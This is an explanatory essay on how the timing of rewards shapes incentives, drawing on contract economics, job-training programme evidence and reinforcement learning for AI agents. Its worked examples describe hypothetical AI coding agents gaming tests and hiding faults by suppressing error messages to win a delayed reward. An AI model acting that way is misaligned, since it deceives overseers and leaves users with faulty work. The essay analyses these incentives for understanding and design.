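# How settlement delays change incentives, from outcome contracts to long-horizon reinforcement learning

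## What is a settlement delay, and why does it matter?

A settlement delay is the time between an act and when its reward becomes fixed. A taxi fare settles at the end of the ride. If a surgeon's bonus depends on how many patients are alive a year after their operations, the settlement delay is at least a year. Governments, investors and banks have written such delays into contracts for job training, social programmes and executive pay, mostly because early results poorly predict the results the payer wants. Companies that build AI systems face a similar decision, since they train many of their models by reward and must choose when to compute it.

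The early measure is usually a proxy for the result the payer wants. Waiting lets the payer measure something closer to that result, but a distant reward can motivate less and depends more on luck. Economists have a theory of how long the best delay is.

### Payment, measurement and the length of the job

A payment delay is time added before money changes hands, whether or not anyone learns anything new in the meantime. A firm that fixes a bonus in December and pays it in March has added three months of payment delay, and nothing that happens in those months can change the amount. Money can also arrive before the reward settles. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) deals with bookings that customers may still change or cancel. Each day's cash includes the effects of changes to older bookings, while the full reward for that day's decision becomes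 visible only as its new bookings mature, 1 to 14 days later. An algorithm that learned from daily cash would wrongly attribute cancellations of older bookings to that day's decision.

The measurement window is the period over which results count towards the reward. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, bills its clients for problems that its AI resolves without a human. It counts a problem as resolved after 72 hours of inactivity if an AI evaluation has confirmed that the bot's response was relevant. Here the window and the settlement delay are about the same length, but they can differ greatly. A contract could count only the first 30 days of results and settle after an audit six months later. A failure on day 31 would then not reduce the contractor's payment, however long the audit took.

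The length of the job doesn't determine the delay either. A weather forecast takes minutes to make and a day to check, while a long program can take all day to write and a minute to test.

### Reward, policy and episode

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the basic loop: the agent observes a situation, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and enters a new situation. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In modern systems it is often a neural network, and training adjusts it to make actions that led to high reward more likely. An episode is one attempt at a task, from a defined start to success, failure or a time-out.

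Training normally aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones marked down:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps after the next one counts for about 35% of its full value. Bista gives the example of a drone that relays a wireless signal. The drone gets the most immediate reward by hovering over a crowd of users, but its battery is low, and a policy that maximizes only the next reward will keep it there until it loses power.

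Raising the discount factor can change which action is better and then change it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which an agent can go left and collect 10 at once, or go right and collect 0, then 50, then lose 50. Going right is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is 4.5 at γ = 0.1, 12.5 at γ = 0.5, and 4.5 again at γ = 0.9. Going right is therefore better only in the middle range, where the gain counts substantially and the later loss counts much less.

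*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines outcome supervision as giving the learner only the total reward for a complete attempt. Process supervision gives it a reward for each step. For a mathematics problem, that is the difference between marking only the final answer and marking every line. Marking only the answer gives full credit to solutions that reach the correct answer through incorrect reasoning, a weakness that *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) discusses.

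Outcome supervision need not be slow, since checking an answer against a key takes a moment. Process supervision does shorten the delay for the early steps, but the marker then has to judge a step before seeing where it leads, and that judgement is one more proxy. (Late rewards also make credit assignment harder, which is the job of working out which earlier actions caused the reward.)

### Three things called a long horizon

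Researchers call a problem "long-horizon" for at least three different reasons, and a problem can have any one of them without the others.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions needed to finish it. *KLong* (2026) describes training on long-horizon tasks. A full task can take more than 12 hours, so the training cuts attempts off at a time limit and raises the limit in stages. A judge model then scores the work against a rubric. The delay between an action and its reward ranges from very short for the last action before the cut-off to nearly the whole attempt for the first.

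The label, the fact that decides the reward, can arrive long after the model has finished its attempt. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a model questions such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F on a given date. The model searches the web, states a probability, and is then finished. The system poses its questions at 20:00, looks up the answers at 20:30 the next day, adds the reward to the stored attempt, and only then updates the model. If the source has not published a usable answer by the time of that lookup, the question goes unscored. Terminology is unsettled even here. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), which also trains forecasters on real events, the episode lasts until the event resolves, although the model does nothing during the wait.

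A training method has a **long optimisation horizon** if it credits an action with rewards from many later steps. The developer sets this horizon. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) contrasts ordinary training, which credits each action with the discounted rewards that follow it, with myopic training, which credits each action only with its immediate reward. Myopic training is the same as setting the discount factor γ to 0, and a developer can use it even on a task of a hundred steps. A forecast that consists of a single answer needs only a one-step optimisation horizon, even if the event is a year away, because there are no later actions whose rewards could be credited to it.

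The distinction matters for anyone who wants a model to produce lasting results, because a longer wait before settlement changes what the reward measures, while a longer optimisation horizon changes which actions get credit for it.

### Short-termism and gaming

Short-termism means favouring real results that show early over larger ones that show late. Gaming means raising the measured result without raising the result that the payer wants. When a trained model does this, researchers call it reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues define as achieving a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it.

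A longer delay affects the two differently, as customer service shows. TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem* reports prices from $0.50 to $2.00 for each problem an AI agent solves, with no agreed standard for "solved". Vendors infer success from the absence of a reply, an escalation or a repeat request. Extending the window from 72 hours to a week would reveal a problem that comes back on day five. But a customer who gave up in disgust would look the same as a satisfied one even after 72 days. The vendor also chooses the measure and sends the invoice, so it has little reason to look for the difference.

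### A worked example

Suppose an agent repairing software can choose between a quick patch and a durable fix. The patch passes today's tests with probability 0.95, but if it passes, it causes a fault within 90 days with probability 0.40. The durable fix is harder to get right, so it passes with probability 0.85, but if it passes, it causes a fault in that period with probability 0.05. These numbers are invented.

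| The agent earns 1 for | Quick patch | Durable fix |
|---|---|---|
| Passing today's tests | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Passing, then running 90 days with no recorded fault | 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 | 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81 |
| The same, when only 5% of patches show a fault | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 | 0.81 |

If the reward settles on today's tests, the agent does better by choosing the patch. This is short-termism, since the patched software does work today. An agent that wrote code to recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers would be gaming. Delaying only the payment doesn't change the agent's choice, because collecting the reward for today's tests on day 90 shrinks the value of both options by the same factor.

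Settling on day 90 reverses the order by a wide margin, but the payer doesn't need to wait that long. If faults of both kinds surface at the same pace, the durable fix ranks higher once about 30% of them have appeared, which happens on day 27 when faults are spread evenly over the period.

The optimisation horizon can undo this. Suppose the agent earns one point on the day the tests pass and loses one point on day 90 if anyone has recorded a fault, and training discounts rewards by a factor γ per day. The patch is then worth 0.95 − 0.38γ⁹⁰ and the durable fix 0.85 − 0.0425γ⁹⁰. The durable fix is worth more when γ is 0.99 (0.83 to 0.80), but the patch is worth more when γ is 0.98 (0.89 to 0.84). The contract and the settlement delay are the same in both cases, but at 0.98 discounting removes five-sixths of the penalty's weight. A system that writes the late reward back onto the stored attempt,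 as *FutureWorld* does, avoids this problem because its reward does not depend on the length of the wait.

As in the example, real software can pass its tests and still cause trouble later. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) had AI agents make a follow-up change to code that either a human or an agent had written, after checking that the agent's version passed the existing tests. In 12 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark, the agents completed fewer follow-up changes on the agent-written code, with a gap of up to 13.1 percentage points.

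A payer may also be able to catch such damage without waiting. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how agents did on the same later tasks when they started from developers' earlier changes and when they started from their own. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work. But two-thirds of their own earlier code already failed tests from earlier tasks. When it passed all of those tests, and the next task was not already solved, the disadvantage disappeared. A payer with a fuller set of tests could therefore have caught most of the damage on the first day. This does not fit neatly with Patel and colleagues' finding of a gap even in code that had passed its tests, so some of the harm may still be undetectable by any test that day.

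Records of live projects are mixed too. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 repositories and found that bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines within 180 days, compared with 2.7% of human-written ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the changes that introduced them and found agents at fault slightly less often than humans. Neither study compares quick patches with durable fixes or supports a figure as high as 40%.

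The difference in bug fixes that Xia and Miller found appeared almost immediately after the code was added, which suggests that a short window can sometimes be enough to rank two kinds of work. Counting all the faults takes much longer. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (Callaghan, van der Spuy and Fischer, 2025) estimated how long faults survived in 16 open-source projects. Many were gone within a day or a week. Among those that lasted more than a day, lifetimes clustered around 256 to 512 days in the Java projects and 128 to 256 days in the Python ones. A 90-day window would miss many of these faults, so the work containing them would be accepted as sound.

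Now suppose the agent can influence the record by hiding faults, perhaps by suppressing the error messages that would have led someone to file a report. Patches still cause faults 40% of the time, but only 5% of patches show one. The patch now earns 0.90, which is again more than the durable fix, since the durable fix can earn at most 0.85 even if the agent hides its faults too. If the agent hides only the patches' faults, the patch earns more as soon as fewer than 15% of patches show a fault, so the agent needs to hide only a little over three-fifths of them.

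The payer is worse off than the 0.90 suggests. Still only 57% of attempted patches pass and then run cleanly, and 37% of the patches that earn the reward are faulty. When the reward depended on today's tests, the agent had no reason to hide later faults, because they didn't affect its reward. The 90-day rule removed the incentive to produce work that only looks good on the day, including work rigged to pass the tests, but it created an incentive to keep faults off the record. When does a longer delay prevent more gaming than it encourages?

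## When does theory say that waiting improves incentives?

According to economic theory, delaying a reward improves incentives for as long as the record of results separates good work from bad faster than the agent's impatience reduces the value of the reward. This conclusion rests on several assumptions, including that the agent cannot hide faults.

### Borrowing from next year

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers may inflate earnings even when investors see through it. Company managers often complain that investors force them to chase this year's earnings. Many economists used to reply that this made no sense, because investors would see through inflated earnings and the share price would not rise.

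In the model, each year's earnings have a lasting part and a temporary part. Investors see only the total, which they use to forecast later earnings and price the shares. The manager can secretly raise this year's total by giving up a larger amount next year, for example by spending less on client service or charging prices that will drive customers away.

Investors know that managers do this, so they subtract the expected inflation from the reported figure. They would subtract it from an honest manager's figure too, making that manager's firm look worse than it is, so every manager inflates. The share price ends up accurate, but the firm still loses the investments that the manager sacrificed.

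The size of the sacrifice depends on how much of the manager's reward settles early. Let π be the fraction of the manager's shares sold at this year's price, α the weight that investors put on this year's earnings in their forecasts, and r the firm's discount rate. The manager keeps borrowing from next year until one more pound of earnings today costs

(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

pounds next year. With π = 0 this equals 1 + r, the efficient level. Now suppose that r is 10%, α is one half, and the manager sells a tenth of the shares early. The manager will then give up as much as £1.83 next year for an extra pound today, although any price above £1.10 makes the firm poorer. Halving the fraction sold early brings the figure down to £1.45.

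In Stein's model, a longer settlement delay only helps, because the whole cost of the manager's choice shows up in next year's earnings and holding the shares costs the manager nothing. Stein also discusses the economist Michael Jensen's opposing view that pressure from the stock market stops managers from spending on projects that mainly benefit themselves. The model includes no such projects, so we can't use it to determine which effect is larger.

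The formula also implies that the temptation is weak where early results carry little information about later ones. Investors in a biotechnology start-up don't expect to learn much from its current earnings, so its managers gain little by inflating them. Stein describes the case of Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker that invested in young technology firms whose running losses did not appear in its own profits. In 1985 a change in accounting standards brought those losses into its accounts. Its new investments of this kind fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research spending kept growing. This fits the model, but it is only one company, and it could have had many other reasons for investing less.

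### Effort moves to whatever counts

Stein's investors eventually see the damage, but some results are never measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what an employer should do about such results. Their leading example is a school that pays teachers for their pupils' test scores. Critics fear that teachers will drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

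They model a homeowner who hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail. A job done with no attention to detail is worthless. The builder will put in a reasonable day's work without a bonus and doesn't mind how the hours are divided between speed and care. They prove that, under these assumptions, any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the builder to put all their effort into speed. The best contract is therefore a fixed price with no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

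The result is so extreme because every hour spent on speed is taken from care. When the two kinds of work support each other, rewarding the measurable one encourages both, which strengthens the case for a bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show what noise does. For a single task that doesn't interact with others, the best strength of incentive is

V / (1 + ρcσ²)

where V is the value of extra effort to the employer, ρ is the agent's dislike of risk, c is how steeply the cost of effort rises, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the measure. If ρcσ² is 1, the agent should receive half the value of the extra effort. Doubling the variance cuts that to a third. They add that an agent who can waste resources on distorting the measure presents the employer with much the same problem, and the remedy is again a weaker incentive.

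Waiting to pay the builder helps only if it gives the homeowner a measurable sign of the builder's care, such as a roof that hasn't leaked after two winters. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2014) studies a job of this type, in which an agent has to bring in business and be diligent about it. The employer sees the business at once but learns only gradually whether the agent was diligent.

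Ownership is an alternative to waiting. An agent who owns an asset bears the later consequences of neglecting it, and nobody has to measure them or write them into a contract. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains. Franchisees, who owned their restaurants' future returns, kept at least 90% of any extra sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. On their account, the company paid its managers a flat wage so that they wouldn't run down the restaurant to raise that month's sales.

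### The best payout date

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, show how long an employer should wait in a wide range of cases where the evidence eventually arrives. A discussion-paper version, which its publisher lists under Inderst and Opp (2019), gives the derivation.

An agent chooses once, at the start, between careful and careless work. Careful work costs the agent k more, and the employer can't see which the agent chose. Evidence then comes in over time, as when borrowers default on loans a loan officer approved. The employer can commit to any schedule of payments that depends on this evidence. Neither side minds risk, but the agent discounts the future at a higher rate. The agent has limited liability, meaning the employer can withhold a reward but can't impose a fine.

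The employer can't punish anyone, so it can only choose which records to reward. It gets the most incentive for its money by paying only for the record that is the strongest evidence of careful work. If the evidence consists of faults, and careful work has fewer of them, the employer should pay a bonus at date t only if no fault has appeared by then.

Suppose that careful work is still clean at date t with probability S₁(t), and careless work with the lower probability S₀(t). A bonus that is worth B to a careful agent is worth only B × S₀(t)/S₁(t) to a careless one. By taking care, the agent therefore gains B × I(t), where

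I(t) = 1 − S₀(t)/S₁(t).

Inderst and Opp call I(t) the informativeness of the record. It starts at 0, when all work looks clean, and approaches 1 as careless work becomes nearly certain to have shown a fault. It never falls, because an employer with a longer record can always ignore the recent part.

The agent will take care only if B × I(t) is at least k, so the bonus has to be worth k/I(t) to the agent. Providing that value at date t costs the employer more than k/I(t), because the agent marks down late money more heavily than the employer does. If Δ is the gap between their discount rates, the employer's cost in today's money is

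k × e^(Δt) / I(t).

The cost of the bonus is lowest at the date when the percentage growth rate of I(t) has fallen to Δ, the gap between the agent's and the employer's discount rates. Until then, another month of evidence reduces the necessary bonus by more than the agent's extra impatience adds to its cost. Only the gap between the two rates matters, so an employer whose agent is equally patient should wait for all the evidence.

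If the agent has a good outside offer, the employer must pay more than k/I(t) just to keep the agent from leaving. With more pay to lose, the agent will take care even when the evidence is weaker, so the employer can pay earlier and avoid some of the cost that impatience adds to delayed pay.

### A worked example

Suppose hidden faults appear at a rate of 5% a year in careful work and 30% a year in careless work, and a contractor discounts the future at 10% a year. The client promises a bonus at date t if no fault has appeared. Each promised pound is worth e^(−0.15t) to a careful contractor, who loses value at 10% a year to impatience and 5% to faults. It is worth e^(−0.40t) to a careless one. The incentive per promised pound is the difference:

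e^(−0.15t) − e^(−0.40t).

The table adds two more invented numbers: care costs the contractor £10,000, and the client discounts at 5% a year.

| Bonus paid after | Incentive per promised pound | Bonus the client must promise | Expected cost to the client today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.19 | £52,500 | £47,500 |
| 3.9 years | 0.35 | £28,800 | £19,500 |
| 7.2 years | 0.28 | £35,300 | £17,200 |
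| 10 years | 0.20 | £48,800 | £18,000 |
| 20 years | 0.05 | £202,000 | £27,400 |

The incentive per promised pound peaks near 3.9 years, which is the best date if the client can promise only a limited sum. The client's expected cost is lowest later, at 7.2 years, because the client discounts a later payment more and is less likely to make it.

With these numbers, settling too early is much worse than settling too late. A bonus paid at one year costs the client nearly three times as much as one paid at the best date, because even careless work usually looks clean after a year. A bonus paid at ten years costs only about 5% more than one paid at the best date.

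If the contractor has another offer that would bring in £10,000 after costs, the package must be worth £20,000 to cover that offer and the cost of care. Informativeness then needs to reach only one half, and the best time to pay out drops from 7.2 years to 2.8 years.

### Forcing employers to wait

Many financial regulators now make banks hold back part of their senior staff's bonuses for several years. In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) asked whether such a rule makes a bank manager more careful about risk.

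In the worked example, if nothing else in the contract changed, moving a fixed bonus from year one to year four would strengthen the incentive, and moving it from year four to year ten would weaken it. But shareholders write the contract, and they can change the size of the bonus or pay more salary in response. They can still obtain any level of care if they pay enough for it. The paper therefore treats the rule as a tax on shareholders that varies with the level of care, and examines which levels it makes more expensive.

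In the model, shareholders want too little care to begin with because they expect taxpayers to rescue the bank's lenders if it fails. This expected rescue lets a risky bank borrow cheaply.

In the first case, a manager could earn just as much at a hedge fund. The bank has to match that offer, so competition sets the total value of the package. To get more care for the same money, shareholders have to tie the money to a longer record of survival, so contracts for more care pay out later. A legal minimum delay slightly longer than the bank's own choice raises the cost of the present level of care and of every lower level. It doesn't affect contracts for somewhat more care, which already pay out late enough, so shareholders respond by asking for more care.

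When a manager has poor alternatives, shareholders can also encourage care by paying a larger bonus without paying it later. The effect of a longer delay then depends on how the evidence arrives. In the examples that Hoffmann and colleagues work through, a slightly longer delay increases care if the effect of care on the failure rate grows over time, makes no difference if that effect is constant, and reduces care if it fades.

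Very long minimum delays backfire by reducing care, whatever the manager's alternatives and however the evidence arrives. More care requires a larger bonus, and a larger bonus costs more to delay. As the delay grows, each extra year adds less evidence relative to the cost of making an impatient manager wait. In the worked example, suppose careful work is worth £25,000 more to the client than careless work. Under a ten-year minimum, care costs £18,000, so the client pays for it. Once the minimum passes about 18 years, care costs more than it is worth, so the client drops the bonus and accepts careless work. In the full model, care falls gradually towards zero as the required delay grows, rather than all at once.

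Shareholders can also get around the rule. A long delay makes a bonus less attractive, so a bank that has to compete for its manager makes up the difference in salary, which the rule doesn't cover. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that a rise in salaries after a new deferral rule would be a sign that the regulator had gone too far. A compulsory malus clause changes nothing in their model, because shareholders already refuse to pay the bonus if the bank fails. A clause that also put salaries at risk could help when the manager has good alternatives.

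Regulators would find this hard to apply because they would need to know how quickly evidence arrives in each job and what the people in it could earn elsewhere. Traders can often move to hedge funds, which the rules don't cover, while executives' alternatives are more likely to be at other regulated banks. The authors expect a single rule for traders, managers and chief executives to backfire for at least some of them. They also point out that deferral leaves in place shareholders' reason for wanting the risk, which could be reduced by requiring them to provide more of the bank's funding.

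### Bad luck and hidden faults

A pass/fail bonus ignores when a fault appeared, even though the timing is evidence of how careful the contractor was. In the worked example, a fault in the first month is nearly six times as likely to come from a careless contractor as from a careful one. A first fault after nine years is about 1.6 times as likely to come from a careful contractor, since most careless work would have failed long before. Under a ten-year contract, the contractor loses the whole bonus in both cases.

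In the basic model, this harshness costs the employer nothing because the agent doesn't mind risk. When Inderst and Opp assume a risk-averse agent, the best contract spreads pay over more dates and outcomes, and the standard for earning a given amount rises with time. A cap on payments also leads the employer to reward records other than the best one. In one of their examples with a cap, the agent is still paid for a while after a fault if the fault came late enough.

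Events that nobody controls raise a similar problem. Suppose accidents void the contractor's bonus at a rate of 5% a year. The peak incentive per promised pound falls from 0.35 to 0.29 and comes earlier, at 3.2 years. But the accidents affect careful and careless contractors equally, so they don't change informativeness, the client's cheapest payout date or the client's expected cost. The client just has to promise about £50,600 at 7.2 years instead of £35,300. A real contractor might well refuse to risk several years' reward on luck, or demand extra pay for doing so. The rule for the payout date leaves out that cost, while Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula includes it. A longer delay that adds a lot of luck and only a little evidence can therefore be a bad choice even when it is optimal in the basic model.

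The more serious omission is that an agent may be able to alter the later measurement, which Inderst and Opp leave to future work. *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short‐Termism* (Marinovic and Varas, 2019) models managers who can inflate their measured performance at the firm's expense. The best contract still defers pay, but a growing share of the manager's incentives vests over time, and pay becomes very sensitive to short-term results. Managers therefore manipulate most in their final years in office.

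When a board may replace its chief executive early, long vesting periods can also encourage the short-termism they are meant to prevent, as Laux (2011) finds in *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment*. Executives who would forfeit unvested options if dismissed have a strong reason to look good when the board decides whether to replace them.

The worked example can be used to estimate roughly how much concealment costs the client. Suppose a careless contractor hides two of every three faults at no cost, so that faults come to light at 10% a year instead of 30%, while a careful contractor hides nothing. The peak incentive per promised pound drops from 0.35 to 0.11. The payout date that costs the client least moves from 7.2 years to 13.9, and the client's expected cost rises from £17,200 to £40,000. Waiting longer is still the right response, because some faults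 still come to light. But the calculation assumes that the contractor hides the same share of faults however long the client waits, and a longer wait may give the contractor more opportunity to hide them. If the contractor can hide five of every six, faults come to light at 5% a year whether the work is careful or careless, and no payout date gives the contractor any reason to take care.

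## Do early results predict lasting ones? Evidence from job training

In the main US job-training programme of the 1980s and 1990s, centres earned bonuses for their trainees' early success in finding work. A randomised experiment found little connection between that success and how much the training had helped, and measuring trainees' success 13 weeks later was not clearly better. This was partly because the centres could influence the measurement. But even without that influence, the records would not have shown what the trainees would have earned without the programme, however long the government waited.

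### How centres earned their bonuses

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 funded training and help with job-hunting for poor Americans. More than 620 local centres ran the programme and had wide freedom to decide whom to admit and what to teach. The federal Department of Labor set the performance measures, and centres that met their targets received extra money for their budgets. Courty and Marschke (2011), in *The JTPA Incentive System*, put the average award in 1987 at about 7% of a centre's budget.

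At first the main measures were the share of trainees who had a job on the day they left the programme and the average hourly wage in those jobs. In 1988 the department began to lengthen the settlement delay by introducing measures taken 13 weeks after exit, and after 1992 it no longer counted results at exit.

The Act aimed to raise trainees' earnings above what they would have been without the programme. Measuring that takes a comparison group and a long time. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, note that an experiment at just 16 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. Managers needed feedback sooner and more cheaply, so the department measured employment and wages instead.

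These early measures could even move in the opposite direction from lasting results. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) explain in *The Performance of Performance Standards* that good training may encourage people to go on to more training or schooling, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later.

Critics worried more about cream skimming, in which a centre admits people because they will score well early, rather than because they will gain the most in the long run. The department set lower targets for centres with, for example, high local unemployment or many trainees on welfare. But it did not adjust for trainees' work histories, so a centre could still improve its score by picking people who had recently held jobs. Because the measures were averages, a centre interested only in its score would have admitted only its most promising applicant. Mississippi paid part of its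 award money to centres that spent at least 85% of their budgets, which gave them a reason to keep admitting people.

### Testing early results against an experiment

In a national experiment in the late 1980s, 16 centres randomly assigned accepted applicants either to a group that could use the programme or to a control group barred from it for 18 months. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) used the results in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* to check whether the kinds of people who scored well on the early measures also gained the most.

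Researchers cannot observe one person's gain from training, because they cannot see how the same person would do both with and without it. The researchers therefore sorted adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as education, race, welfare receipt, time since their last job, and training centre. For each group, they estimated the gain by comparing people who had access to the programme with people in the control group. Surveys provided data on earnings and employment for the first 18 months and, for a smaller sample, 30 months. The researchers then checked whether groups with better early results had larger gains.

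For women, early results mostly did not predict lasting ones. Groups whose average hourly wage at exit was a dollar higher had earnings gains over 18 months that were $578 lower. Differences in that wage accounted for only 8% of the variation in gains between groups (an R² of 0.08). In seven of eight comparisons, better results on the women's employment measures went with smaller gains.

Employment was a somewhat better guide for men. Groups with an employment rate 10 percentage points higher at exit gained about $250 more per member over 18 months. The same difference at 13 weeks was associated with a gain about $1,870 larger over 30 months. Both results were statistically significant only at the 10% level, and higher employment at exit was associated with a smaller gain in the share of months worked over 30 months.

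This evidence is weak. The researchers estimated 32 such relationships. Seven were significant at the 10% level, four negative and three positive, and chance alone would produce about three significant results. The estimated gains were also imprecise. Among the groups of women that the researchers list, gains over 18 months ranged from about $170 to $1,870, with standard errors from about $390 to $1,310. Even an early measure that tracked the true gains perfectly would have explained only part of the variation in such noisy estimates. The experiment gives little reason to think that the measures predicted gains, but it doesn't show that high scores meant low gains.

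Outcomes measured at 13 weeks seem to have predicted the gains no better than outcomes measured at exit, but the evidence that they predicted them worse is weak. Heckman and colleagues write that the share of variation explained nearly always fell with the later measure, although in their table it fell in 10 of 16 comparisons. Eight of the 16 compared hourly wages at exit with weekly earnings at 13 weeks, which are different measures. The other eight used employment, which the researchers defined in the same way at both dates, and the later figure explained less in four of them and more in four.

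The theoretical result that a longer record is never less informative doesn't apply here, because the department replaced one snapshot with a later one instead of keeping a longer record. By the later date, more luck had affected who was in work.

Heckman and colleagues found six other studies that made similar comparisons. Four reached much the same conclusion, although one used data from the same experiment. Burghardt and Schochet (2001) studied the Job Corps, a federal training programme for young people, and compared centres that ranked in the top third for three years running with centres that ranked in the bottom third. They found no systematic difference in how much the centres helped trainees over four years.

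The most favourable of the six studies, by Zornitsky and colleagues (1988), looked at a scheme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. Every early measure rose with the earnings gains. Results at three months predicted the gains better than results at exit, and waiting until six months added little. The trainees had similar backgrounds and trained for the same kind of work, and Heckman and colleagues think few took further training afterwards. In a scheme like this, waiting a few months can improve the measure.

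### What the experiment could not detect

The comparison between groups tests only whether the measures led centres to admit the right people. Bonuses could also affect what the centres did with the people they admitted. In an example from Heckman and colleagues, classroom training would raise a trainee's earnings by 100 but add only 20 to the centre's score, while help with job-hunting would raise earnings by 40 and add 40 to the score. A centre trying to maximise its score will offer help with job-hunting, and the trainee's earnings will rise by 60 less than they could have. Heckman and colleagues point out that data collected after the bonuses began would not reveal this loss.

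The bonuses might also have had a benefit that the experiment missed. If they made staff work harder, and every trainee gained an extra $100 as a result, the differences between the groups would have stayed the same. The researchers knew of only one study of this effect in a comparable programme, which found that incentives at a British employment agency improved productivity in small teams but not in large ones.

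### Did choosing easy cases do harm?

Cream skimming wastes money only if the easy cases gain less than the people they displace. To test whether they do, Heckman and colleagues ranked the trained and untrained groups separately by earnings and compared people at the same rank, such as the median earner in each. This assumes that training does not change anyone's rank.

Among women, the bottom fifth earned nothing over 18 months with or without the programme, so their estimated gain was zero. The gain was fairly steady at around $800 from the 20th to the 90th percentile, and higher at the very top. By this estimate, choosing stronger applicants would not have reduced a centre's effect on earnings and might have increased it slightly. But the centre would have turned away the people in greatest need, whom the Act also directed centres to serve.

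The results at 30 months are less reassuring. After 18 months, women on welfare had gained about $920 and other women about $710. After 30 months, women on welfare had gained an estimated $3,620 or so, while the others had lost about $950. These estimates are imprecise, and most of the researchers' other comparisons between groups of women showed no significant difference. But if the gap is real, a centre that avoided welfare recipients would have missed people whose gains took more than 18 months to show.

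In *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems* (2011), Heckman, Heinrich and Smith conclude that critics had overstated the problem of centres admitting people who were easier to place. Centres did tend to do this, but many of the differences in who took part arose before admission, because some eligible people didn't know about the programme or chose not to apply.

### Choosing the exit date

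An earlier federal training programme let centres decide when a trainee officially left. Some centres kept people enrolled for two or three years after last contact, which delayed counting unemployed trainees as failures. Under the 1982 Act, the department required centres to remove anyone who had received no services for 90 days.

That still left centres up to 90 days to choose the measurement date. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, studied how centres used this time. Centres had reason to record trainees with jobs at once, because about a quarter of those who had a job at exit were no longer in it three months later. They also had reason to keep trainees without jobs enrolled until they found work or the 90 days ran out.

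Centres followed this pattern closely. In a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), Courty and Marschke report that doing so raised the recorded employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%. The jobs were real, but the centres recorded people's employment status when it looked best. In the theory, the employer sets the settlement date, but these centres could choose it within limits, so a longer wait gave them more chances to record a good result.

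The end of the accounting year created another opportunity. Suppose a centre must reach an employment rate of 60%, has recorded 200 leavers, and is still holding 30 unemployed people who have finished their training. These numbers are invented, but Courty and Marschke derive the rule that the centre should follow:

| Leavers with jobs so far | Rate so far | Best number of the 30 to record this year |
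|---|---|---|
| 140 of 200 | 70% | All 30, since the rate stays above 60% |
| 130 of 200 | 65% | 16, which brings the rate down to just over 60% |
| 110 of 200 | 55% | All 30, since the centre has already missed its target |

Centres behaved roughly in this way. At the end of the year, those far above or far below their target removed unemployed trainees sooner.

Courty and Marschke found signs that timing exits used up resources as well as rearranging the accounts. Raising the targets could have corrected only for the rearranging. Trainees' earnings rose less at the centres that timed exits the most. Centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the accounting year, and people who trained in June gained less. Badly run centres may have timed exits more and taught people less, so the comparison between centres doesn't prove that timing caused the smaller gains.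 The June pattern is harder to explain that way, although people who train in summer may differ from those who train at other times.

The centres' gaming of exit dates may also partly explain why the experiment found only a weak link between scores and gains. Heckman and colleagues used the exit dates in the centres' own records both to work out trainees' employment at exit and to count the 13 weeks after it.

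### Keeping people in work until week 13

The move to 13-week measures made the exit date less useful to centres, because they had less control over whether a trainee would still be employed three months later. They soon found ways to influence this. In early 1994, Courty and Marschke surveyed the centres that had taken part in the experiment. Nine of the 11 administrators who answered the relevant questions said staff had begun tracking former trainees until the end of the 13 weeks. One centre called them in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Others paid for childcare, transport or clothing, or pressed employers to keep people on until the third month. All the administrators said they stopped contacting people after the 13 weeks.

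Some of this help may have had lasting value, since a person who gets through the first three months of a job may stay for years. But none of the centres had a financial reason to care what happened from week 14 on, and their answers suggest that this influenced what they did.

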